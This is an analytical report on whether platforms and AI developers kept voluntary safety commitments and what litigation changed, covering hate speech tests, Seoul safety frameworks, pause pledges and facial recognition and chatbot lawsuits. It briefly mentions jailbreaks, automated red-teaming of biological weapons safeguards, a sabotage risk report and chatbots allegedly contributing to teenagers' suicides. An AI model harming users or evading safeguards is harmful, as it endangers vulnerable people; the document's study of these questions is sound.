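To check the official results, some of the organisations ran unannounced "shadow" tests. In spring 2021, shortly after the official test, groups in five countries reported 658 posts. Feijoo and Berecz (2021) found in *First Shadow Monitoring Report 2021* that the platforms reviewed almost 13 per cent fewer posts within 24 hours than they had during the official test in the same countries. The removal rate was similar, at 60.5 per cent in the shadow test and 62.8 per cent in the official one. A smaller shadow test of 269 posts, published by INACH (2022), an international network of groups that monitor online hate, also found removal rates similar to the official ones. The companies seem to have reviewed posts faster when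 they expected a test, but made much the same decisions about removing them.

The Commission called off the official test in 2023, while negotiating a new version of the code with the companies. One participant told Michalon that the Commission had not wanted to put extra pressure on the companies. It paid for a shadow test instead. The results, reported by INACH (2023), were much worse than the previous year's official results. Facebook removed 29 per cent of the posts reported by ordinary users and 77.7 per cent of those reported by trusted flaggers. YouTube removed 12 per cent and 29.4 per cent respectively.

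YouTube removed 90.4 per cent of reported posts in the official test of 2022, but its lower rate in the shadow test may not mean that its removals collapsed as soon as the Commission stopped checking. Only 20 organisations took part in the shadow test, compared with 36 in the official one, and they found it hard to tell what YouTube had done because it almost never replied to them. The gap between ordinary users and trusted flaggers is more reliable evidence, because it appears within a single test and also in the official results of 2022. Removal rates for the two groups differed by 25.4 percentage points that year, up from 13.5 in 2021. A company that concentrates on reports from expert organisations will look better in a test run by those organisations than it does to everyone else.

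The next official test took place in November and December 2025, more than three years after the last. By then the revised code was part of the Digital Services Act and subject to yearly audits. The European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) warns against comparing the results with earlier ones because the method had changed. Every platform tested except X also disputed a significant share of the cases or classed them as errors, apparently often because the organisations had used the wrong reporting channel. The platforms reviewed 57.7 per cent of the cases in time, which was again enough to meet the target.

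How quickly a platform assesses reports can also be a poor guide to what users experience. In Slovakia, the organisation digiQ found that TikTok took a median of half an hour to assess a report from an ordinary user in 2025, but left up nearly 80 per cent of the reported content. Facebook's median was 41 days, according to INACH's *digiQ’s 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*. If digiQ was right about which posts were illegal, TikTok was easily meeting the code's deadline while leaving most of the reported hate speech online.

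Despite its faults, the hate speech code produced a figure that people outside the companies measured and could track over time. After seven years of the disinformation code, nobody had a comparable figure for whether disinformation was spreading less.

### Britain's interim codes

The UK government's voluntary interim codes of 2020, on terrorism and child sexual abuse, left even less evidence of whether companies followed them. The government published the codes on the Home Office page *Online harms*, where it encouraged companies to take account of the nature of their services, the risks to their users and the technology available. The page did not list any companies that had agreed to follow the codes, or link to a review of how many had done so.

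Without that information, the interim codes aren't evidence for or against relying on voluntary promises. Platforms may have adopted the recommended measures because of the codes or because they expected the Online Safety Act, or they may already have had them in place. The last explanation is plausible because the Home Office included examples of existing good practice in the codes. To tell these explanations apart, the government would have needed to record what each company was doing in 2020 and check again before Ofcom's codes came into force in March 2025.

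## Did AI developers keep their voluntary commitments?

Platforms that signed the EU's codes had to report on a template or submit to tests. AI developers have mostly made commitments to governments without agreeing to such reporting or testing, so outsiders have had to judge them by what they chose to publish. Some of the earliest and simplest commitments were about selling facial recognition to the police.

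### Pauses on police sales

In June 2020, during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd, three large American companies announced limits on facial recognition within four days. IBM first told Congress in a letter that it would no longer offer general-purpose facial recognition software (Access Now, *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*, 2020). Two days later, Amazon barred the police from using Rekognition, its nearly four-year-old service, for a year (Vanian, *Amazon bars police from using its facial recognition technology for a year*, 2020). The next day, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that the company had not been selling the technology to the police and would not do so until there was a national law governing it (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Amazon implements a one-year moratorium on police use*).

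Only Amazon's pause had an end date. The company hoped that a year "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules", and it exempted organisations that used Rekognition to find missing or sexually exploited children (DW's *Amazon bans police use of facial recognition tech* (2020)). Democrats in Congress had proposed a bill to restrict federal officers' use of facial recognition, but the year passed without a national law. In May 2021 Amazon extended the pause "until further notice" (Inquirer's *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021)).

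Amazon therefore kept its promise and went beyond it, which suggests that companies don't always drop a promise as soon as it costs them sales. The pauses probably lost the companies few sales, however. Microsoft said it had no police sales to give up, and The Independent noted that most American police departments bought their software from lesser-known firms. This also means the pauses can't have done much to reduce police use of the technology, whereas a national law would have applied to every supplier.

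### Scoring the White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the eight commitments. Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, agreed on about three-quarters of them, and settled the rest with their co-authors. They used only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports.

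The average score was 52 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The table gives the average for each commitment.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermark AI-made audio and images, or record their origin | 92% |
| Report publicly on what models can do and their risks | 64% |
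| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 53% |
| Attack models to find their weaknesses (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% |

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their weights. Wang and colleagues also give a higher average, 22.9 per cent, elsewhere in the paper. The two averages differ because they list Palantir among the companies that scored zero but give it full marks in their table of results. Either average is the lowest for any commitment.

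For example, one of the three indicators for model weights covered the companies' promise of a "robust insider threat detection program", meaning a system for catching employees who might steal or leak a model. A company scored 1 only if it had published evidence of such a programme for its models or AI services. Anthropic scored 1 because its safety framework mentioned one, while Amazon scored 0 because Wang and colleagues found no evidence of one that covered Nova, its main model.

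Amazon may well have had such a programme, because it runs one of the world's largest cloud computing businesses and has plenty of reasons to watch for dishonest employees. The indicator can't distinguish a company that has no programme from one that doesn't discuss it, so it measures disclosure rather than conduct. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and secrecy about security can be sensible. However, at least one company had disclosed each of the three measures for protecting weights, so the others could probably have said more without helping thieves.

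The method can also overstate how well companies did. Anthropic got full marks for watermarking because it made no models that produce audio or images. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84 per cent. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child safety organisations, even though Wang and colleagues thought the encryption on its platforms prevented the detection of child abuse.

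Scores on individual indicators suggest that companies were most willing to publish information that helped them sell their products. All 16 described what their models could do, but only five published safety evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a standing arrangement to share non-public information about their models with the US government. No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI.

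Some of the low scores reflect badly drafted commitments more than broken ones. The White House asked all 16 companies for much the same things, although some of them did little model development and had few model weights to protect. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first seven signatories did better than the next eight because the commitments were closer to what those seven already did. If so, a high score may be weak evidence that the commitments changed a company's behaviour.

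Journalists and former employees can reveal what company documents leave out. A year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had squeezed internal testing of GPT-4o into one week. A whistleblower said that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for red-teaming based on its documents about a later model, o1. Both accounts could be accurate, because a company can describe its tests fully and still rush some of them.

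Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher quoted by Transformer, thought most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta, for example, paid outsiders to report flaws but excluded jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The commitment was so vague that these schemes arguably complied with it.

### The Seoul deadline

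At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a promise that was easier to check. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would name the thresholds at which the company considered a risk intolerable, and the company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them.

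The deadline was 10 February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a technology watchdog, found that ten of the 16 companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. It gave Anthropic the highest grade, a B-, and gave six companies an F. OpenAI and Google had also published frameworks that dealt with serious risks such as biological weapons, but the group found the risk thresholds vague in every framework.

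Elon Musk's company xAI had published only a draft framework. It also missed its own deadline for a complete one, according to All Global News' *XAI Safety Report Missing* (2025), which credited The Midas Project with noticing. xAI had a framework by December 2025.

Four more companies had joined the Seoul commitments by then, and 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the research non-profit METR, which tests AI models, shows that ten of the 12 were among the original 16 signatories. Of the other six original signatories, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, and four, including Mistral and China's Zhipu, had published nothing that counted as a framework. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in June 2026, two years after they signed.

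Some of the published frameworks also omit the hardest part of the promise, the conditions for halting deployment or development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares all 12. Three (Magic, Cohere and Nvidia) have no conditions for halting deployment, and four (Naver, Cohere, Amazon and xAI) have none for halting development. All 12 do explain how the company may update the framework.

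Mündges and Park found something similar in the platforms' reports on disinformation, which described policies at length but included few results. But the Seoul promise at least had a deadline and a required document, so outsiders could tell within days which developers had missed the deadline. The White House commitments had neither, and Wang and colleagues needed 30 indicators and hundreds of documents to reach a less certain answer.

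### Pausing only if rivals do

The most demanding promise in a safety framework is to stop work on a model that the developer can't make safe. Anthropic had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place, but it removed that language in version 3.0 (February 2026).

The promise had always had exceptions. According to GovAI, the original 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. Both exceptions were in footnotes, and many readers thought the company had bound itself to pause. GovAI's researchers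 say Anthropic failed to correct this impression.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that the total risk depends on every developer. If one paused while the others carried on, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore split the policy in two. It promised to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its rivals did, but turned more demanding measures, such as security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing its models, into recommendations for the whole industry.

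GovAI gives another reason, which is that a burdensome promise can distort the tests that trigger it. If a developer must pause when its model passes a threshold, it has a motive to conclude that the model has not passed. Under Anthropic's old policy, for example, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to develop a safety case explaining how it had reduced the risks. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached this point, but conceded that ruling it out was becoming increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like.

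Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold. It kept the next higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and it promised regular risk reports on all its public models, which may cover much of what the safety case would have contained. But Anthropic removed the requirement when it could no longer say with confidence that it did not apply.

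The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause, in some cases making them depend on what competitors did. The reviewers called this moving the goalposts. GovAI's researchers had worried that other companies would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to lower their own commitments. The index doesn't establish that they did, since all four companies face the same competition and could have reached the same decision separately.

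These exceptions are hard to reconcile with what the companies promised in Seoul. In Freshfields' summary, which doesn't mention rivals, a company must not develop or deploy a model if it can't keep a risk below its own threshold. A company may have a good reason to go ahead anyway, but it would still be breaking the promise.

Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the index on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Overall, Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The best grade for safety frameworks alone was Anthropic's B-. The reviewers found that some frameworks lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. They recommended, for instance, that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to overrule the company's safety advisory group.

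These grades warrant some caution. The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, and several of its reviewers share its concerns, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Four of the nine companies did not answer its survey. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their model weights and let customers add their own safety controls. That may be a fair complaint about the grade, but it doesn't explain why Mistral never published the framework it had promised. The finding on pause pledges is more reliable than the grades because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a framework.

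On 30 November 2026, Anthropic delayed the release of its next frontier model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against hacking, although it had not promised to do so. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in an essay that also proposed legislation for the whole industry. He said the delay could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

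The delay shows that a company can act with restraint after dropping a commitment to do so, just as Google could keep showing fact-checks after it withdrew from that part of the disinformation code. But Anthropic chose the delay's length and will decide when it ends. The delay is also a poor test of whether the company would accept a real loss, because its share price rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*) and six weeks is far shorter than the open-ended pause that its earlier policy implied.

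### What the promises produced

Defenders of voluntary commitments point out that no AI company had published a safety framework before September 2023, and that 12 had done so a little over two years later. Several people told Transformer that the White House commitments were a good first step, because companies could act faster than legislators and give them working examples to study.

The frameworks did create a shared vocabulary. Most of them now define a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model needs stronger protection. Anthropic asks whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI and Microsoft have very similar thresholds, so an outside expert can ask several companies the same question and compare the answers. Lawmakers in California and New York have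 since drawn on the frameworks.

Companies also began to publish unwelcome results. METR cites OpenAI's finding that some versions of its models, tested before it added safeguards, were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Anthropic gave the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, access to new models before and after release. In a review of its first year under its policy, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some standard techniques out of other tests. Without a published policy, nobody outside the company could have noticed these lapses. In response to the late tests, Anthropic extended the interval between rounds from three months to six.

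There is some evidence that setting public goals leads developers to do the work. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of building, by January 2027, an internal system that could find ways around its biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing the system with bounties it had run between April and September. Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had met it, but it had described the test in advance.

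It is harder to show that the promises caused these improvements. Developers had commercial reasons to test their models, and those that scored best on the White House commitments may already have been the most careful. As with Britain's interim codes for platforms, nobody recorded what each company was doing before it signed. The evidence that promises mattered is strongest for the frameworks, since several companies modelled theirs on Anthropic's and many published one only after promising to in Seoul.

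Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also found that safety benchmarks, company policies and government safety institutes had multiplied, but not as fast as companies' use of AI. The defence therefore holds better for what companies learned than for whether they restrained themselves. They learned how to test for dangerous abilities and published some of their findings, but four of the leading developers loosened the promise that would have obliged them to stop. METR, which introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, never expected them to be enough. Its researcher Chris Painter told Transformer a year later that the industry would eventually need "external assessments with teeth".

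## What did litigation change?

AI developers could loosen their promises because nobody outside the companies could enforce the original wording. Judges can enforce their orders, and people who think an AI system has harmed them can sue without waiting for a regulator or a legislature. But judges only answer the questions the parties bring, and what they can order depends on the kind of case.

### Who can sue, and for what

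In a judicial review, a judge can declare that a public body acted unlawfully, cancel its decision or order it to act differently. The judge can sometimes also award damages for a breach of human rights. People can use this procedure against a police force but not usually against a private company.

Public authorities can also sue companies. In the United States, state attorneys general use consumer protection laws to seek financial penalties and injunctions, which are court orders to do something or to stop doing it. They don't have to find an injured person willing to go to court.

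Most private injury claims, in which someone asks for compensation, end in a settlement. The two sides can agree to changes that a judge might have had no power to impose, and they can agree to keep the terms secret.

American copyright owners have an unusual advantage because, if they registered a work in time, they can claim statutory damages without proving a loss. These are normally between $750 and $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful. A company that has copied hundreds of thousands of books therefore has a strong reason to settle.

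### Bridges and the test of legality

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near two of South Wales Police's deployments of live facial recognition (LFR) in Cardiff, in December 2017 and March 2018. He was not on a watchlist and nobody stopped him, but the force did not dispute that its cameras had recorded his face. He asked for a judicial review with Liberty's support. He lost in September 2019 and had permission to appeal by November, according to *Court of Appeal to hear facial recognition technology challenge* (Law Society's Gazette, 2019).

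His main argument rested on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Any interference with this right by a public authority must, among other things, be "in accordance with the law". Holgate and Farbey, the judges in the 2026 case against the Met, explained what this requires. The police need some basis in domestic law, which for LFR is their common law duty to prevent and detect crime. The rules must be published and comprehensible. People must also be able to foresee when the police may use the power, so the rules can't give officers so much discretion that its use depends on their individual wishes.

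Two cases about stop and search show how much discretion the law allows the police. Under the Terrorism Act 2000, officers could search people on a hunch, and the European Court of Human Rights held in 2010 that this left too much room for arbitrary decisions. The UK Supreme Court later accepted a power to search for weapons. To use that power, the police needed evidence that it was necessary, had to limit it to a defined area and period, and had to explain each search to the person being searched.

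More intrusive methods need more precise rules. The Court of Appeal considered live facial recognition more intrusive than keeping photographs and notes on a database, but less intrusive than keeping fingerprints and DNA. The rules do not have to be in an act of Parliament. Published police policies can be enough if they operate within a legal framework and can be effectively enforced. A force that fails this test can therefore pass it later by rewriting its own policy.

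In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled against the force because its documents did not properly settle who could go on a watchlist or where officers could use the cameras. One watchlist category was "other persons where intelligence is required", which could mean almost anyone. The court also found that the force's data protection impact assessment wrongly assumed that live facial recognition did not infringe Article 8. The force had also breached its equality duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, although the judges saw no clear evidence that it was.

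Bridges lost the argument about proportionality. The judges thought LFR's potential benefits were great and its effect on him minor, and that this effect did not count for more because other people had experienced it too. This severely limits what a passer-by can achieve in court, because the main objection to LFR is that it scans so many people. Judges who give each scan almost no weight and won't add the scans together will rarely find a deployment disproportionate.

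The Court of Appeal made three declarations that South Wales Police had acted unlawfully. It awarded no damages and did not order the force to stop using live facial recognition, and each side paid its own costs. The force did not appeal.

Although the remedy was modest, the ruling set a precedent for every police force in England and Wales. It also influenced the College of Policing's national guidance and gave forces a legal reason to have their software tested for bias.

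### The policy that passed

The Met was still correcting its rules nearly four years after Bridges. In May 2024 Shaun Thompson, whom officers had questioned after a false match, and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, brought a claim against the force. They argued that its policy still put too few limits on who could be on a watchlist and where officers could use LFR. The Met accepted that parts of the policy were unclear and might seem more permissive than it intended. It asked for time to review the policy and published a new one on 11 September 2024.

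Big Brother Watch says the case "has already driven meaningful change", including the removal of broad watchlist categories for victims, people at risk of harm and associates of those on the list. This may give the case too much credit. Holgate and Farbey noted that the Met had decided on 14 March 2024 to review its policy, about three weeks after officers stopped Thompson but two months before he and Carlo went to court. The case could still have influenced what the review changed. The Met also narrowed some categories without abolishing them, so victims of serious crime and vulnerable people can still go on a list if specific intelligence suggests they will be in the area.

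The new policy allows LFR for three purposes:

- **Hotspots:** Officers may use LFR in or near crime hotspots, and in places where missing people are likely to be. To identify crime hotspots, the Met divides London into a grid of hexagons and scores each one by the number of crimes over three years, the harm they caused and the number of days on which they happened.
- **Protective security:** Officers may use LFR to protect critical infrastructure, or at a public event if intelligence points to a threat. They used it at the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2025 and at Heathrow Airport that November.
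- **Specific intelligence:** Officers may use LFR where they have reason to expect a particular person who is eligible for a watchlist.

Each purpose has its own watchlist rules. For a crime hotspot, the list may include people suspected of the types of offence common there, people suspected of serious crimes, people wanted by the courts and people subject to certain court orders. An officer must apply in writing, with assessments of the effects on the community, equality and data protection. A more senior officer must refuse if a less intrusive method would work or if the intrusion outweighs the benefit.

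Thompson and Carlo amended their claim to challenge this policy. They accepted that the police could use LFR in principle, but argued that the policy still let officers use it in almost any busy part of London. Holgate and Farbey rejected the claim on 21 April 2026. Crowd size is not a criterion in the policy, and the Met had used LFR in very different hotspots. About 97 faces a minute passed the camera at a shopping centre in Shepherd's Bush, compared with nine a minute in Thornton Heath.

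In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026), the claimants also objected that the Met could identify a hotspot partly from "operational experience". The High Court took this to mean the force's collective knowledge of crime in London, applied to a fixed standard, rather than one officer's hunch. It found the safeguards "materially different" from those in *Bridges*.

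The Met's policy filled both gaps the Court of Appeal had identified. This is roughly how Gikay expected existing law to work, with judges finding faults and the police correcting them without a new statute. But because the faults were in the written rules, the Met could correct them and still scan more people. Big Brother Watch says 4.2 million faces were scanned in London in 2025.

### What the claimants did not argue

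Thompson and Carlo did not argue that the Met's use of LFR was disproportionate or that it had breached its equality duty. The judges therefore decided only whether the policy was clear enough to count as law. William Page, who teaches law at Birmingham, wrote on the legal blog Inforrm that leaving out the equality duty was a missed opportunity. The claimants did suggest that the police might use LFR too often in areas with large ethnic minority populations, but the judges said this was "no more than faintly asserted".

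The claimants' choice not to argue proportionality is easier to understand. Bridges had lost on that point, and in 2026 the judges repeated the Court of Appeal's view that a scan has a negligible effect on a passer-by. The Met's own policy is stricter on this point. Under it, officers must treat a deployment as less likely to be proportionate if it affects more people. A future claimant might do better to show that officers ignored this instruction at a particular deployment than to attack LFR as a whole.

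The judges also left open a question about how the Met used its watchlists. In 2023 and 2024 the lists had about 10,000 to 17,000 names, and some were exactly the same size, which suggests that officers had used one list in several places. This would weaken the link between the people on a list and the place where officers used it. But the claimants had not prepared this part of their case well enough for the judges to reach a conclusion, and the question concerned how officers applied the policy, not how the Met had written it.

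A longer watchlist gives the software more faces to confuse with an innocent person's, so it is hard to accept the judges' reasoning that adding people with no connection to the area intruded no further on innocent passers-by. Their own judgment includes the laboratory's finding that, at the Met's former threshold, false alerts were ten times as common with 10,000 images on the list as with 1,000. The Met has since raised the threshold, so the extra risk may now be small.

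After the ruling, Thompson said he intended to appeal, and Big Brother Watch began raising money for the appeal. As of early December 2026, no decision on whether it can go ahead appears to have been reported, so the judgment stands for now.

### After the police won

Holgate and Farbey said explicitly that a court's finding that a policy is lawful does not mean the court has found it wise. The Met's commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, nevertheless called the ruling a victory for public safety (O'Brien, 2026, *Met Police win landmark court case over use of live facial recognition*) and used it to argue against over-regulation (Jones, 2026, *Scotland Yard can keep using live facial recognition on people in London*).

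Two months later the Met announced plans for dozens of fixed cameras in central London. Rowley said that policing would fail if it could not "keep pace with criminals through technology" (Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026)). According to Foot, Rowley expected the cameras to scan hundreds of thousands of faces a day. At 300,000 a day, the Met would scan as many faces in two weeks as it did in all of 2025.

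The judges had not considered permanently fixed cameras. The claimants pointed to the system in Croydon and asked them to think about where such systems might lead, but the judges declined to speculate, as the Court of Appeal had in Bridges. This is a sensible rule for a court, but it means a police force can win a case about moveable cameras and then install fixed ones with greater public legitimacy.

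The ruling probably did not cause the expansion, since the Met had run its pilot before the judgment and the government had already announced more vans. But a defeat would have forced the Met to revise its policy before going further. Page thought the victory had strengthened the case for wider use, at a time when the Home Office was deciding what to put in its new law.

### Facial recognition in American courts

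In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams in front of his family for a theft he had not committed. Their software had matched a blurred image from a shop's security camera with an old photograph of him. A security contractor who had not witnessed the theft then picked him out of a set of photographs. This was retrospective facial recognition, not LFR, but it had also misidentified someone.

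Williams sued, and in June 2024 the city settled *Williams v. City of Detroit* for $300,000 and a set of binding limits. Detroit's police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a facial recognition result. They also may not put a person the software identified in a photo line-up unless other evidence connects that person to the crime. The second limit matters because the software picks out people who look like the suspect, and a witness may easily mistake one of them for the suspect too. The police also agreed to train officers and to review earlier cases in which they used the technology to get an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

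These rules are more specific than anything the judges ordered in Bridges, and they deal directly with what led to Williams's arrest. But Bridges applied across England and Wales, whereas these rules bind only one police force, and others in the United States can choose whether to adopt them.

Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition searches, faced a stronger law in Illinois. Since 2008, the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act has required companies to get people's written consent before collecting scans of their faces. People can sue for at least $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each deliberate or reckless one. The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview under the act in May 2020. In the 2022 settlement of *ACLU v. Clearview AI*, the company agreed to stop giving most private companies and individuals across the United States access to its database. It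 also agreed not to sell to police in Illinois for five years.

Clearview could still sell to its main customers, federal agencies and the police in other states. A separate group of claims from across the country ended in March 2025, when a judge approved a settlement that gave the people in Clearview's database a 23 per cent stake in the company, worth about $52 million on paper. The settlement did not require Clearview to delete the images, and it gave the claimants a financial interest in the company's success.

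The first settlement is still the clearest case of a lawsuit stopping a facial recognition company from selling to a whole class of customers. It depended on a specific, binding law that Illinois had passed 12 years earlier. In Britain, where Clearview faces only general data protection law, the company was still contesting the Information Commissioner's 2022 fine in October 2026 (Burt 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). Clearview told the tribunal that having to delete the data could end its business.

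### Young users and social media

American law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Lawyers for young people have therefore sued over the platforms' design, including endless feeds and autoplaying videos. Two juries reached verdicts in March 2026.

In *New Mexico v. Meta*, the state's attorney general accused Meta of misleading the public about how safe its platforms were for children, and the jury ordered the company to pay $375 million. A day later, a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman who had used their services since childhood. It awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial.

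The New Mexico penalty was less than 1 per cent of Meta's annual revenue. The smaller Los Angeles award may matter more, because that case was a test for well over a thousand similar claims. If a thousand claimants each won $6 million, the companies would owe $6 billion. But other juries may award less, and may doubt that a particular product caused a claimant's depression or anxiety.

Neither verdict by itself required the companies to change their products. New Mexico had to ask a judge for such changes in a separate stage of its case. Meta had already introduced more restrictive accounts for teenagers in 2024, while these suits were pending, but legislators were then also pressing it to protect children.

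### Chatbots, books and frontier models

Families have brought similar claims over chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother in Florida sued Google and the company behind Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024. The companies argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In May 2025 a judge declined to accept this argument at that early stage and let most of the case proceed. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families on undisclosed terms.

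Character.AI had by then stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, about a month after the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued it in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Both companies acted before any trial, which supports Weil's view that developers respond to what they expect to pay. But the suits were not the only pressure, since in autumn 2025 federal officials opened an inquiry into companion chatbots and California passed a law on them.

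In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, after Florida sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI points to its protections for younger users. The attorneys general can seek changes for everyone who uses ChatGPT in their states, whereas a family can settle its own claim without any change to the product.

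Authors have won the largest payment. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three writers sued Anthropic in August 2024 for training its models on their books. The judge ruled in June 2025 that the training was fair use, which needs no permission, but that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from millions of pirated copies. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion for about 480,000 works, or roughly $3,000 each. At the statutory maximum of $150,000 per work, it could have owed about $72 billion.

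Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files, but it did not have to withdraw or retrain its models. The case made piracy expensive but gave AI developers a judge's support for training on books they had bought. As in *Thompson and Carlo*, the litigation strengthened the legal position of the practice it challenged. Another judge could still disagree about fair use, because one trial court's ruling does not bind the others.

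In the most ambitious suit, the consumer group Public Citizen and other non-profits are asking a court to stop the development of more advanced models. They sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and on company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

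California's law allows injunctions, but private claimants must show that they lost money or property because of the practice, which is difficult when the main harm is a future catastrophe. A judge may also hesitate to settle a question that Congress is debating. Even if the suit fails, it could discourage executives from publishing warnings that lawyers might use against their company. Outsiders depend on such disclosures to judge voluntary commitments.

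### Time, money and secrecy

Times in the table run from the event that led to each claim, where that event has a clear date. The LFR claims in London have two rows because Thompson settled his claim over the old policy before he and Carlo lost their challenge to the new one.

| Case | Time from harm to outcome | Remedy | Did conduct change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | 2 years 8 months | Declarations | Forces got clearer rules; LFR spread |
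| Thompson, old policy | 10 months | Undisclosed payment | The Met narrowed its policy, but had decided on a review before the claim |
| Thompson and Carlo, new policy | 1 year 7 months from the policy | None | No; the Met expanded its use of LFR |
| *Williams v. City of Detroit* | 4 years 5 months | $300,000 and limits on arrests | Yes, in one force |
| *ACLU v. Clearview AI* | 2 years 4 months from public exposure | Limits on sales | Yes, for most private customers |
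| *New Mexico v. Meta* | 2 years 3 months from filing | $375 million | Not through the verdict itself |
| Los Angeles social media trial | Harm built up over years | $6 million | Not through the verdict itself |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | 1 year 11 months | Undisclosed | Yes, before the settlement |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* | About 4½ years from the first downloads | $1.5 billion and destruction of files | Pirated library destroyed; training continued |
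| Attorneys general against OpenAI | Pending | Not yet known | Too early to say |
| Public Citizen and others | Pending | Seeks a halt to development | Too early to say |

Most of these cases took between two and five years, which is slow for the people involved but fairly quick compared with legislation. Bridges got his ruling less than three years after the police scanned his face, and six years after that ruling Parliament still had not passed a law on LFR. But two years is a long time in AI, and Anthropic had released several generations of models by the time it settled with the authors.

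The cost of suing also limits who can do it. Big Brother Watch promised to cover Thompson and Carlo's liability for the Met's legal costs if they lost. The two claimants asked the court to cap that liability at the amount raised for the case. According to 11KBW (2025), the chambers of two of the Met's barristers, the judge refused in September 2025 because Big Brother Watch could reasonably add money from its own reserves. The judge also noted that money the police spend on a case is no longer available for policing. This is a fair point, but without a cap, a wrongly stopped person with no organisation behind them could hardly afford to challenge a policy.

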